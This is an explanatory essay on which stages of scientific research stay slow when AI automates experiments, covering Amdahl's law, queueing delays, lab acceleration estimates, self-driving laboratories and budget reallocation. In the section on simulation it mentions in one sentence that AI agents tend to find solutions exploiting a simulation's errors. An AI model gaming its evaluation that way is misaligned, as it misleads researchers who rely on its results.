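# Which research stages stay human-paced when AI automates experiments

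## What makes a research stage human-paced?

Scientific research goes from a question to an accepted or usable result in stages. Researchers frame the question, read what others have found, design an experiment, obtain money and permission for it, run it, analyse the data and send the result to reviewers or regulators. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now complete some of these stages, chiefly the reading, design and analysis, in hours instead of the weeks or months a research team used to need. Other stages take about as long as they ever did because researchers must wait for patients, committees, referees or growing cells.

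A research stage is human-paced when its duration depends on people's work, on waiting for people or institutions, or on their rules, so that faster computation alone does not shorten it. This definition excludes some stages that are very slow for other reasons, and it groups together delays that have little in common except their length.

### From a question to a published result

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, built Robin from several AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. One agent reviewed the literature, which led to the hypothesis that patients might benefit if a layer of cells behind the retina cleared away debris more vigorously. Another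 agent assessed candidate molecules, and people in the laboratory tested ten of them on cells. A third agent analysed the measurements and found a compound that had the desired effect. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the compound switched on, and people ran that experiment too. Robin also used the data from the first round of tests to propose a second batch of candidates, of which ripasudil, a drug that doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, performed best.

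All this, from the first idea of building Robin to the submission of a paper, took two and a half months. FutureHouse announced the result on May 20, 2025, and the paper appeared in *Nature* a year later. Some of that year evidently went into more research, since FutureHouse's later update lists results that the first announcement lacked, including validation in human retinal stem cells and a second proposed mechanism. Ripasudil was still not a treatment for this disease when the paper appeared. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team accepts that the candidate needs further validation before anyone can consider it viable.

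### Four reasons for delay

Cells in a dish need time to grow and respond, whether a student or a robot is monitoring them. This wait is a fixed natural duration, and it can be longer in animal research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the examples of mouse colonies that take many months to breed to the right genotype, and disease models that give a first meaningful reading only after the animals have aged.

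A stage can also be human-paced because people do the work themselves, whether it is physical or mental. In Robin's case, people carried out every physical experiment. Lawyers who negotiate the transfer of a biological sample between two universities also do this kind of work, as do referees who read manuscripts. The hours that a person or machine spends working on a stage are its hands-on time, which is often a small part of the total time the stage takes.

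Much of the rest is waiting for limited capacity. A sequencing machine may be busy with other people's samples, or a committee may have forty applications to review first. Blekhman reports that finding scientists willing to review a paper now takes months, and that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, only part of which is spent reading it.

Finally, a rule can set a minimum length for a stage. In the United States, a company must wait 30 days after filing its application before it can start testing a new drug on people, unless the Food and Drug Administration allows an earlier start. An approval can also be slow because of a queue, when the committee could lawfully decide tomorrow but has not reached the file. Changing the law would not help the applicant in that case.

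Strictly speaking, only hands-on work, waiting for capacity and minimums set by rule are human-paced. A natural process would take just as long in a laboratory without people. Both kinds of delay matter equally to someone waiting for a medicine, but the cause of a delay determines what can be done about it. Automation can take over hands-on work, and extra capacity can shorten a queue. A minimum set by rule lasts until whoever made the rule changes it. Researchers can get around a slow natural process only by studying a different process or measuring something that shows up earlier.

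That last option means the natural duration of an experiment is partly a human choice. A reader's comment under Blekhman's essay gives an example from the Robin project. Robin had proposed testing the drugs on cells taken directly from the retinal layer, and giving those cells fragments of real photoreceptors to clear. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, because these were available and quick. The experiment therefore took less time, but presumably also resembled a human eye less closely.

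Most stages are human-paced for several reasons at once. A test in mice has to wait for the animals to breed, for an animal-welfare approval to get through a queue, and for technicians to do the injections. Knowing that the mouse work took nine months is therefore not enough to tell how much time a faster computer, a larger staff or a more lenient committee could have saved.

### Elapsed time and throughput

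Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a stage or project to its end. Throughput is the number of projects or experiments that a laboratory, journal or whole field completes in a given period. People often use "faster" for both, which is seriously misleading here because it is easy to raise throughput a great deal without shortening any stage or project.

Suppose a cell test takes three weeks and a laboratory runs ten at a time, about the size of Robin's first round. Robots and more incubators might let it run a thousand at a time, raising throughput a hundredfold. Each test would still take three weeks, so a scientist who needs the result before planning the next experiment would wait as long as before.

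Higher throughput sometimes shortens a project. If testing a thousand candidates in one round finds a winner that testing ten per round would have found only in the fifth, the laboratory saves four rounds, or twelve weeks. This works only when researchers can list the candidates in advance. When the second experiment depends on a surprise in the first, running more copies of the first is of limited help.

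### What must follow and what can overlap

The Robin project had this kind of dependency, since its second batch of drugs drew on data from the first. Other tasks depend only on when they start. For instance, researchers can write the analysis software for a trial while a factory makes the pills.

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method for handling such dependencies that grew from work at the chemical company DuPont. For each job in a project, the planner identifies which jobs immediately precede it, which immediately follow it, and which can run at the same time. A job can start only when all its predecessors have finished. The planner works forward through the project to find the earliest possible completion date, then backward from that date to find the latest each job can finish without causing a delay. Some jobs have time to spare. The jobs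 that have none form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called the critical path. A delay to any job on this path delays the whole project by a comparable amount.

Two details of the method fit research well. Kelley and Walker count waiting for materials or for the authorisation of funds as a job, with a duration and a place in the diagram, although nobody is working on it. They also allow for two jobs that could technically run at the same time but must not, because one would create a safety hazard for the other. Drug testing follows a set order partly for this reason. Researchers could physically give an untried compound to thousands of patients at once, but they test it on animals and then on a few people first.

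Speeding up an activity shortens a project only if the activity is on the critical path, the longest path through the work. Suppose a company needs a supply of the drug (six months), an ethics approval (four months) and analysis software (three months) before a trial can start. All three can begin today, so the trial starts in six months. If AI writes the software in a week, the trial still starts in six months. *Linear programming*, an article from the Project Management Institute, makes this point about managers who pay to speed up activities off the critical path and gain nothing. If a better process then cuts manufacture from six months to one, the trial starts only two months earlier, because the ethics approval has become the longest wait.

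Research is harder to chart than construction. Kelley and Walker considered jobs of uncertain duration, with applied research in mind, and found no satisfactory way to measure how critical such a job is. Scientists also return to earlier stages. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents the process as a line from question through idea and design to testing, but adds that what a scientist learns at the design stage may make her revise the question or drop it. Each return means repeating some stages, including slow ones.

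### Amdahl's law

When stages do follow one another, the ones that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can run. Amdahl (1967) made this argument about computers, in response to engineers who expected great gains from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to have to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve this work but was unlikely to cut it to a third. The whole could then run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest. He concluded that effort spent on speeding up the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

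Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name takes only a few lines. Let a project last a time T. A share p of that time goes to stages that AI accelerates by a factor s, and the remaining share, 1 − p, stays as it is. The untouched stages still take (1 − p)T. The accelerated ones take pT/s. The speed-up S of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

S = T / [(1 − p)T + pT/s] = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

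As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). No improvement in the accelerated stages can raise S above that value.

In a hypothetical 12-year research programme, AI makes 4 years of the work ten times faster. Those 4 years become 0.4 and the other 8 are unchanged, so the programme lasts 8.4 years, a speed-up of 12/8.4, or 1.43. If the accelerated work took no time, the programme would still last 8 years, a speed-up of 1.5, so the tenfold gain already delivers most of the speed-up possible from accelerating that work.

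The untouched stages used to take up 67% of the programme's time, and now they take up 95%. This changes what is worth improving next. Making the AI's part a hundred times faster, instead of ten, would save another 0.36 years, while shortening the untouched stages by a tenth would save 0.8 years.

Several writers have applied the formula to science. Blekhman supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project's timeline, so making them even a hundred times faster would save less than 5%. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, sorts the obstacles in science by what is scarce: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where companies must still build prototypes,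 convince regulators and replace fleets. Duraisamy's guess for pure mathematics is 90%.

| Case | Share of time accelerated | Speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if it runs 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and hypotheses (Blekhman) | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Commercial aviation (Duraisamy) | 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Invented 12-year programme | 33% | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
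| Pure mathematics (Duraisamy) | 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The shares in the table are assumptions, and all the results depend on them. The next section covers measurements from biomedical laboratories. But the table does show where a better AI makes a difference. In the first three rows, a system that works a hundred times faster gives almost the same overall speedup as one that works ten times faster. In mathematics, the better system nearly doubles the overall speedup.

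Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so disputing a conclusion drawn from it means disputing its assumptions. The first is that the stages run one after another. If they overlap, p has to be the accelerated share of the critical path, and the speed-up may be smaller than the formula gives because another path becomes the longest.

It also assumes a fixed amount of work. Computer engineers found this too pessimistic in their own field, because people with more processors solved larger problems instead of solving the same problems sooner. Justin Rattner of Intel noted in a caption to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential part shrinks to almost nothing on these larger problems. Similarly, a laboratory could use its faster AI to consider a million molecules instead of a thousand. The project would gain coverage, but the stages that AI doesn't speed up would still take 8 years.

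The assumption I would single out for suspicion, were this a forecast, might be put impersonally: the untouched stages may not stay untouched.

Suppose the 8 years consist of two attempts at the same 4-year test, the first a failure. If better design work avoids the failed attempt, the programme lasts 4.4 years and the speed-up is 2.7, far above the supposed ceiling of 1.5. Duraisamy similarly concedes that the proportions may shift once AI crosses some threshold of ability. The model in Agrawal and colleagues can represent this effect because it multiplies the productivity of the four stages instead of adding their durations. Doubling the yield of good ideas then doubles total output, while a very unproductive stage greatly reduces it. The two calculations are compatible, since one adds durations and the other multiplies success rates. AI can exceed Amdahl's ceiling if it makes later failures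 rarer, but not if it only speeds up a stage.

### Why queues lengthen

The stages that AI doesn't automate can also get slower. When earlier stages speed up, more candidates reach the same test bench and more manuscripts reach the same referees, and the extra load lengthens waits much more than most people expect.

The simplest queue model has one server, such as a single reviewer who handles applications in order of arrival. Applications arrive at random times, and some take longer than others. Utilisation, u, is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. If an application takes one day on average to review and four arrive in a five-day week, u is 80%.

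The average wait follows from two observations. Measure time in units of one average handling time, and call the average wait before handling begins W. A new application has to wait for everything already there, and in this model even the half-finished application on the desk needs, on average, one more full unit. So W equals the average number of applications present. That number also follows from Little's law, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a teaching note on this model, uses for its own derivation: the number present equals the arrival rate times the time each one spends in the system. Here the arrival rate is u per unit, and each application spends W + 1 units there, its wait plus its handling. Hence W = u(W + 1), which gives

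W = u / (1 − u)

The average wait is one handling time at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. For the reviewer above, going from 80% to 95% means handling 4.75 applications a week instead of 4, an increase of 19%. The average wait rises from 4 working days to 19, although the hands-on time is still one day. The share of applications that wait more than ten working days rises from about one in nine to more than half.

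Backlogs form because applications arrive irregularly. In a quiet week the reviewer runs out of applications and can't save the idle hours for the busy week that follows. A reviewer with plenty of slack soon clears the backlog from a busy spell, but for one working at 95% of capacity, the next busy spell tends to arrive first.

Above 100% load, the average wait never stabilizes. If six applications arrive each week and the reviewer can handle five, the backlog grows by one a week. After a year, 52 applications are waiting and a new one will wait more than ten weeks; after two years, the wait is more than twenty. Throughput still looks excellent, because the reviewer is never idle and completes five applications every week.

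Real institutions differ from the model. Committees have several members and meet on fixed dates, journals reject some papers unread, and discouraged applicants go elsewhere, which keeps backlogs from growing forever. Steadier arrivals would shorten the waits, and more erratic ones would lengthen them. The figure of 19 is therefore unreliable for any particular ethics board, but the steep rise in waits near full capacity applies much more widely.

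In the invented 12-year programme, we can't safely assume that the stages AI left untouched would still take 8 years. If the extra load on shared facilities, boards and referees made those stages 45% longer, the delay would cancel the 3.6 years that AI saved.

Keeping waits short means paying for capacity that sits idle part of the time. Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do so, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. A later section considers whether money saved elsewhere in research could pay for such spare capacity more widely.

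## How much faster does a laboratory project get when AI does most of the work?

The ceilings in the previous section were based on guesses about how much of a project AI can accelerate. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace such guesses with published figures. It estimates that a three-year biomedical project would go a little under two times faster with current AI systems and ten times faster with far better ones. The tenfold figure requires ethics committees and journals to also become a hundred times faster. If they keep their present pace, the speed-up falls to about four times.

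### Nine tasks and twenty speed-ups

The group, from two research institutes in Vienna, divides a project into nine tasks: reviewing existing knowledge, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, obtaining ethics approval and permits, carrying out the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the manuscript, and getting it published. The group classes carrying out the experiment as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive, including ethics approval, which depends on a committee's schedule.

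The group then searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, for reports of AI or automation speeding up any of these tasks. They found 20 acceleration factors, 8 for cognitive work and 12 for physical work, in 16 publications. Most are either below 3 or very high, above 50 for cognitive tasks and above 10 for physical ones.

The low speed-up factors for cognitive work come largely from outside science. They are 1.3 for consulting, 1.7 for professional writing and 2.2 for programming. The high factors come from software that does a whole task alone. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another, BioResearcher, completed a cycle of purely computational research in about 8 hours instead of the usual 7 to 14 weeks, a reported speed-up of 150 to 300 times.

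These two comparisons measure different kinds of time, so they don't belong on the same scale. The editors' 10 to 40 hours are hands-on time. The factor of 150 to 300 is right only if all 1,176 hours in the seven weeks count, including nights and weekends. Counting 40-hour working weeks instead, which is also defensible, gives a factor of 35 to 70.

The twelve speed-up factors for physical work include both measurements and projections. Three of them, one measured and two projected, come from a single study of automated protein engineering by Rapp and colleagues. Their project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12, which makes it one to two times as fast. They thought better planning could have cut the time to two months, and uninterrupted operation to a week or two. Another of the twelve factors comes from a former PhD student's recollection of repeating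 years of work in a week on a robotic platform.

Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, reports two more speedups from its internal data. It says customers get publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, and publish twice as fast, in one year instead of 1.96. The company has reasons to choose flattering figures, but even these show a much smaller gain for the whole project than for producing the data.

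Hebenstreit and colleagues based their scenarios on the two clusters. They assume that current systems make all work 2 times faster, and that future systems, which would do expert-level research with little or no supervision, make cognitive tasks 100 times faster and physical tasks 25 times faster. They consider the figures for future systems a cautious reading of the upper cluster, but warn that published speed-ups are probably on the optimistic side.

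### The three-year project, recalculated

The model is a version of Amdahl's law, with the part that AI cannot accelerate given in months:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

The hypothetical project lasts 36 months, about as long as a PhD. Cognitive work takes 24 months and physical work takes 12, including 3 months for processes with a fixed natural duration, such as cell growth. If the cognitive work and the compressible physical work both go twice as fast, they take 12 and 4.5 months. With the fixed 3 months, the project takes 19.5 months, which is 1.8 times faster. In the maximum scenario, cognitive work goes 100 times faster and compressible physical work 25 times faster, so the project takes 3.6 months, which is 10 times faster. The fixed part then makes up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

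In this example, automating cognitive work also saves more time than automating the laboratory. The project takes 12.2 months with the best AI for cognitive work and an unchanged laboratory, compared with 27.4 months with the best robots and unchanged cognitive work.

All of this holds only if the 24 cognitive months are spent working. Some of them go to ethics approval and publication, where most of the time is spent waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one finding that peer review took 17 weeks and another that a referee spends about six hours on a review. Doing the review a hundred times faster would save less than six hours, unless the referee also started it sooner.

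If 6 of the 24 months are spent waiting for committees and referees, and that wait does not get shorter, the maximum case takes 18/100 + 9/25 + 3 + 6 months, or about 9.5 months.

| Scenario | All cognitive time compressible (Hebenstreit and colleagues) | 6 of the 24 months are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 months | 36 months |
| Current systems (2x) | 19.5 months, speed-up 1.8 | 22.5 months, speed-up 1.6 |
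| Future systems (100x and 25x) | 3.6 months, speed-up 10 | 9.5 months, speed-up 3.8 |

The change matters little at a factor of 2 and a great deal at the maximum. Once AI has cut all the compressible work to about half a month, the parts that stayed fixed take up nearly all the project's time, and each additional fixed month adds nearly a month to the total. Speeding up the cognitive work a thousand times instead of a hundred would save less than a week.

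Six months is an assumption, but a reasonable one given the group's own survey. Eight researchers reported how long each task had taken in one of their real projects. Ethics approval and publication together averaged 16 months, about 30% of all cognitive time, and 30% of 24 months would be a little over seven months. Some of the 16 months was work rather than waiting, because the publication category includes revising the paper.

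The survey's projects lasted 72 months on average, 20 of them physical. If a quarter of the physical time is fixed, as in the example, and the 16 months for ethics and publication do not shrink, the formula gives about 22 months in the maximum scenario, a speed-up of 3.3.

In their maximum scenario, Hebenstreit and colleagues suppose that ethics boards, referees and editors have the same AI and delegate to it wherever appropriate. A board that accepted an AI's assessment overnight would remove the wait. The tenfold speed-up is therefore a prediction about institutions as well as technology, and either part could easily be wrong even if the other is right.

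The model also puts the tasks in a single sequence, although teams overlap them, and leaves out idle periods and delays. The group believes that these errors partly cancel. Another simplification is that the list of experiments is fixed. One surveyed researcher recalled spending 12 months in the laboratory optimising the wrong thing. Faster laboratory work would only have produced the wrong answer sooner, whereas an AI that prevented the mistake would have saved the whole year, a saving that no acceleration factor in the model can represent.

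### What eight senior researchers expected

The eight had each led or coordinated a biomedical study that appeared in a prominent journal, such as *Immunity* or *Nature*, between 2020 and 2025. Their projects took 36 to 118 months. Carrying out experiments took longest, at 20 months on average, followed by publication at nearly 14 and data analysis at 12.

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the maximum scenario and judge speed-up factors of 100 and 25 for their own projects. All seven who answered about experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high, as did seven of the eight who answered about forming hypotheses. For carrying out experiments, seven of eight thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high. One of them had needed blood samples from 200 people, and collecting them could not be rushed. Another had to observe an effect three months after an intervention.

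The respondents were more optimistic about ethics approval and publication. Six of seven thought a hundredfold speed-up of ethics approval was plausible or too low, and five of eight thought the same about publication. These answers count against the recalculation above, though the respondents were considering a world in which committees and editors had already adopted the technology. One respondent said the speed of peer review and of co-authors' replies could not be changed.

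The group also listed twelve possible limits on acceleration. Only one, the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools, worried every respondent. Two called it a moderate limit, four a major one and two a crucial one. They disagreed about biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial and one called insignificant, as one would expect if some projects followed patients and others mostly analysed data. The formula does not include slow absorption, but a laboratory that spends a year learning to trust a system gets no speed-up from it during that year.

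Eight people can show very little about researchers in general. Even if they were a random sample and all eight agreed, the share of all such researchers who agree could be as low as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. If seven agreed, it could be as low as 47%. These eight were not a random sample. All had published in leading journals, and all saw a table of reported speed-ups before they answered. Leading a laboratory also doesn't make someone a good forecaster of AI. Their accounts of how long their own projects took deserve more weight than their predictions, though those accounts rely on memory.

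### What self-driving laboratories speed up

The factor of 25 for physical work assumes that robots do the bench work. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this design to Eve, a robot system for early drug discovery, and its predecessor Adam, which formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Such laboratories gain speed by running samples in parallel, working at night, and choosing experiments well.

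Running experiments in parallel produces the largest speed-up figures. The speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected include one from Burger and colleagues, whose mobile robot handled 16 samples at a time and did 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days. A person who needed half a day for each would have taken 344 days, about 40 times as long. But this comparison assumes that the person does one experiment at a time, and chemists can also run several at once. The factor of 40 describes throughput, not how long any one reaction takes.

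*Infrastructure First* (2026) gives a more extreme pair of figures: in a day, an automated system makes up to 6,048 thin films, while a human chemist rarely exceeds about ten organic reactions. These figures don't show a 600-fold speedup, because depositing a film and synthesising a molecule are different jobs. A rate of one film every 14 seconds also doesn't show how long each film takes from start to finish. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore proposes that anyone who reports throughput also state the duration of a batch, the number of devices in parallel, and the cost of failed attempts and retries, though few headline figures include all of these.

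Running a machine around the clock gains at most a factor of 4.2 over a person on ordinary shifts, because a week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40. A projection in the Vienna review puts the gain from continuous operation at a factor of two to three. This can shorten elapsed time as well as raise throughput, because an experiment that finishes at midnight can lead straight to the next.

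The benefit of choosing experiments well is harder to measure. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) define an acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. Across the studies they reviewed, the factor ranges from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. But the reference method is usually random choice, which no competent chemist would use. In a small simulated comparison, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best synthesis temperature, and the algorithm needed 10.

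The algorithms do better with more variables. Shields and colleagues compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables, using data from earlier experiments. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, and fewer experiments do not always take fewer days. Suppose random search needs 60 tests, the algorithm needs 10, and each test takes a week. An algorithm that waits for every result before choosing the next test finishes in ten weeks. A robot with room for 60 samples finishes the whole random search in one week. Choosing tests in batches of five cuts the algorithm's time to two weeks, but it then chooses less well. Using the algorithm always saves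 materials, but it saves time only when the laboratory lacks room to run every test at once. Adesiji and colleagues find that the algorithm's advantage over random search in the quality of results peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then declines because random search catches up with enough tests.

### Six rounds in six months

How fast one large recent project appears depends heavily on whether one measures throughput or elapsed time. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a tube with machinery extracted from bacteria, instead of inside living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of reaction mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the data went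 back to GPT-5 for another round. The best recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, or roughly 200 mixtures a day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), it ran thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. But it completed only six rounds of experiments in those six months. The last three took two months in total, or about 20 days each.

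The biology required very little of the project's time. The intended incubation time was 20 hours, so six rounds would have needed five days of incubation if all the plates in a round had run side by side, which is under 3% of the project's length.

Each round used between 32 and 146 plates, so they did not all run at once. At busy times, plates also sat in the incubators for longer or shorter than planned. Between rounds, people reformulated stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate and reduce precipitation, bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested, redesigned the DNA template, and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. People also wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the reagents, and repeated the promising recipes by hand in larger tubes. A different company grew the DNA. Much of the elapsed time was therefore human-paced, even though robots did nearly all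 the pipetting.

The speed-up can't be calculated because no human team ran the same search for comparison. Smith and colleagues believe the scale would have been impossible otherwise, which is plausible for 36,000 mixtures, but it is unclear whether people would have needed nearly that many to find an equally cheap recipe. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to a new paper describing the previous best recipe. The improved DNA and extract were also introduced in that round, so not all of the gain came from GPT-5.

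### Repairs, supplies and building time

A robot breakdown at night can cancel the benefit of running experiments overnight. If staff leave at six in the evening and return at eight in the morning, a fault at a random moment while they are away costs seven hours on average. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, observe that current designs often assume near-perfect automation, with robot arms that rely on every object being in its exact place. They tested having an operator steer the arm remotely, using a camera and a three-dimensional mouse. Volunteers finished an interrupted transfer, put back a missing vial holder, and picked up a dropped vial. This removes the journey to the laboratory, but somebody still has to be awake. The title of an article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students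 fix them from bed*, suggests that laboratories give this job to graduate students.

Other systems are designed to require a person at certain steps. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory in which the robot cannot start until a technician standing at the machine has certified the set-up. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, work stops until a person intervenes. People also handle supplies, as at Ginkgo, where staff loaded and unloaded the reagents and consumables.

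Building an automated laboratory also takes time. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report*, which covers the year to March 2026, describes a University of Toronto programme with about 50 self-driving laboratories. A company that grew out of the programme reportedly discovers cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods do, but the programme as a whole was still in its build phase three years into a seven-year grant. Construction can take longer than the time the robots save on a single unusual project, though it matters little when hundreds of projects share the equipment.

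### Waits that belong to the material

Even a perfectly reliable robot would have to wait for its samples to grow. Many human cell lines divide about once a day, so growing a million cells into a billion takes ten divisions and about ten days.

Animal experiments extend the wait to weeks or years. *Beyond SMILES* (2026) describes testing a peptide meant to help nerve tissue recover from injury. In the animal, inflammation appears in the first three days, new cells multiply around days 7 to 10, and recovery of function shows on day 28. An AI can propose the peptide in an afternoon, and robots can test thousands of compounds a day on cells, but it still takes 28 days to see whether the animal recovers function. Studies of ageing take even longer, because laboratory mice commonly live for two to three years.

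Research on materials and crops also involves waiting. To test whether a metal part survives a billion small loads, an engineer must apply all billion, which takes 19 months at 20 loads a second. A plant breeder testing how a wheat variety copes with drought needs a dry season, and most fields produce one wheat harvest a year.

### Shortening the wait itself

Researchers have found ways to shorten many of these waits, usually by changing the conditions or testing something else. Some waits depend more on the method than on nature. The Vienna review describes an automated materials platform that cut sintering, the heating that fuses a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes.

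Accelerated ageing is the oldest general technique. Chemical reactions run faster when warm, and a common rule of thumb holds that the rate doubles with every 10 °C. A test at temperature T for a product that people will store at temperature U then runs faster by a factor of

2^((T − U)/10)

If ageing doubles in speed with every 10 °C, a sterile package stored at 25 °C ages 2³, or 8, times faster when tested at 55 °C, so 46 days in a warm chamber stand in for a year on the shelf. If the true rate rises by a factor of only 1.8 per 10 °C, the same 46 days represent about nine months. More seriously, heat can start processes that never occur at room temperature, such as a plastic softening or a protein unfolding, and the test can miss damage from light or humidity. Manufacturers of medical devices therefore usually run a real-time test alongside the heated one. They can start selling based on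 the heated test while the real-time test continues, so the real-time test doesn't delay the launch, although it still takes just as long.

Fatigue testing has a similar shortcut. Ultrasonic machines vibrate a metal specimen about 20,000 times a second and complete a billion cycles in 14 hours, plus pauses for cooling. But the specimen can heat up, and some metals respond differently to such rapid loading. The test also leaves almost no time for corrosion, which acts together with fatigue over years in a real bridge or aircraft.

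Plant scientists published a method called speed breeding in 2018. They grow plants under about 22 hours of light a day and harvest the seed early, which gives up to six generations a year of spring wheat or barley, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. The gain is smaller for winter wheat, which needs a cold period before it flowers. Speed breeding shortens the time needed to cross plants and fix traits, but it doesn't show how a variety yields in a field with real soil, weather and pests, so breeders still run field trials over several seasons.

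Researchers can avoid waiting on an animal by using organoids, small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells, instead. Organoids can show within days whether a drug harms human gut or liver tissue, and in some respects they resemble a patient more closely than a mouse does. But most lack blood vessels and an immune system, and a single tissue cannot show what happens after the liver has converted a drug into another substance. Organoids also take a fixed time to grow. Brain organoids need months to mature because their cells develop at roughly the same pace as those of a human foetus.

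The project with GPT-5 used a substitute of this kind, cell-free synthesis, which spares researchers from growing bacteria for every test. They still grow bacteria to make the extract, but one batch serves a great many reactions. To test so many recipes, the robots used tiny wells, where the mixture gets less oxygen than in a larger tube. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the lowest cost per gram in tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells. If they had relied on those yields, they might have discarded it. One of the top recipes produced visible amounts of only six of the dozen other proteins tested.

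Simulation removes the physical wait. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that it should filter candidates for real experiments, not replace the experiments, because simulations are often crude approximations and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit their errors. In protein design, for example, Ding (2026) reports in *Scaling Science* that researchers who screened candidates with the structure predictor AlphaFold 3 got a substantial proportion of false positives.

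Errors like these cause longer delays as the fast stages speed up. Suppose a quick test passes every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones. If AI proposes 10,000 candidates and 10 of them are good, the quick test passes about 110, of which 100 are bad. All 110 then need the slow test in animals. If a laboratory has enough cages to test 20 candidates at a time and each round takes four weeks, it would need six rounds, or 24 weeks.

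## Can money and staff freed by automation speed up the remaining stages?

More cages would shorten that wait. With a cage for each of the 110 candidates, the laboratory would finish its animal tests in four weeks instead of 24. It might pay for the cages with the money it saves by using AI for other work. But each test takes four weeks, so adding more than 110 cages would not shorten the wait any further.

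Amdahl's law treats the length of the unautomated stages as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility of spending freed money to shorten them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead lets a laboratory move its budget to wherever it does the most good. In one example, infinitely productive machines raise the rate of progress 2.25 times, where Amdahl's law would give 1.5. The difference comes entirely from the money that the machines free, so it exists only where a laboratory can use that money to speed up the remaining stages.

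### How the model works

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, divides research into many tasks. People can do any of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory uses a machine only for tasks where the machine does more work per dollar than a person. It pays market prices for staff and equipment, and divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

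If r is the amount of work done on each task, the rate of progress P is

P = A × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here A stands for everything else that affects progress, including how far the field has already come. The parameter θ (theta) sets how strong the bottlenecks are. If θ were 1, the formula would be an ordinary average, and plenty of work on one task could make up for very little on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so progress stops if any single task gets no work at all.

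At θ = −1 the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the numbers' reciprocals. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gives the example of a cancer project that does every task at a rate of 1 until half the tasks become infinitely fast. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 2, whereas their ordinary average is infinite.

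Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In this model the two are related by

σ = 1 / (1 − θ)

so θ = −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, and each task stays with whoever does it now. A laboratory that spends its budget well then uses about 0.5% more machine work relative to human work. Since its use rises by less than the price falls, the laboratory's total bill for machine work goes down, which frees money for other tasks. If σ were above 1, better machines would attract so much extra use that they took a larger part of the budget, leaving less for everything else.

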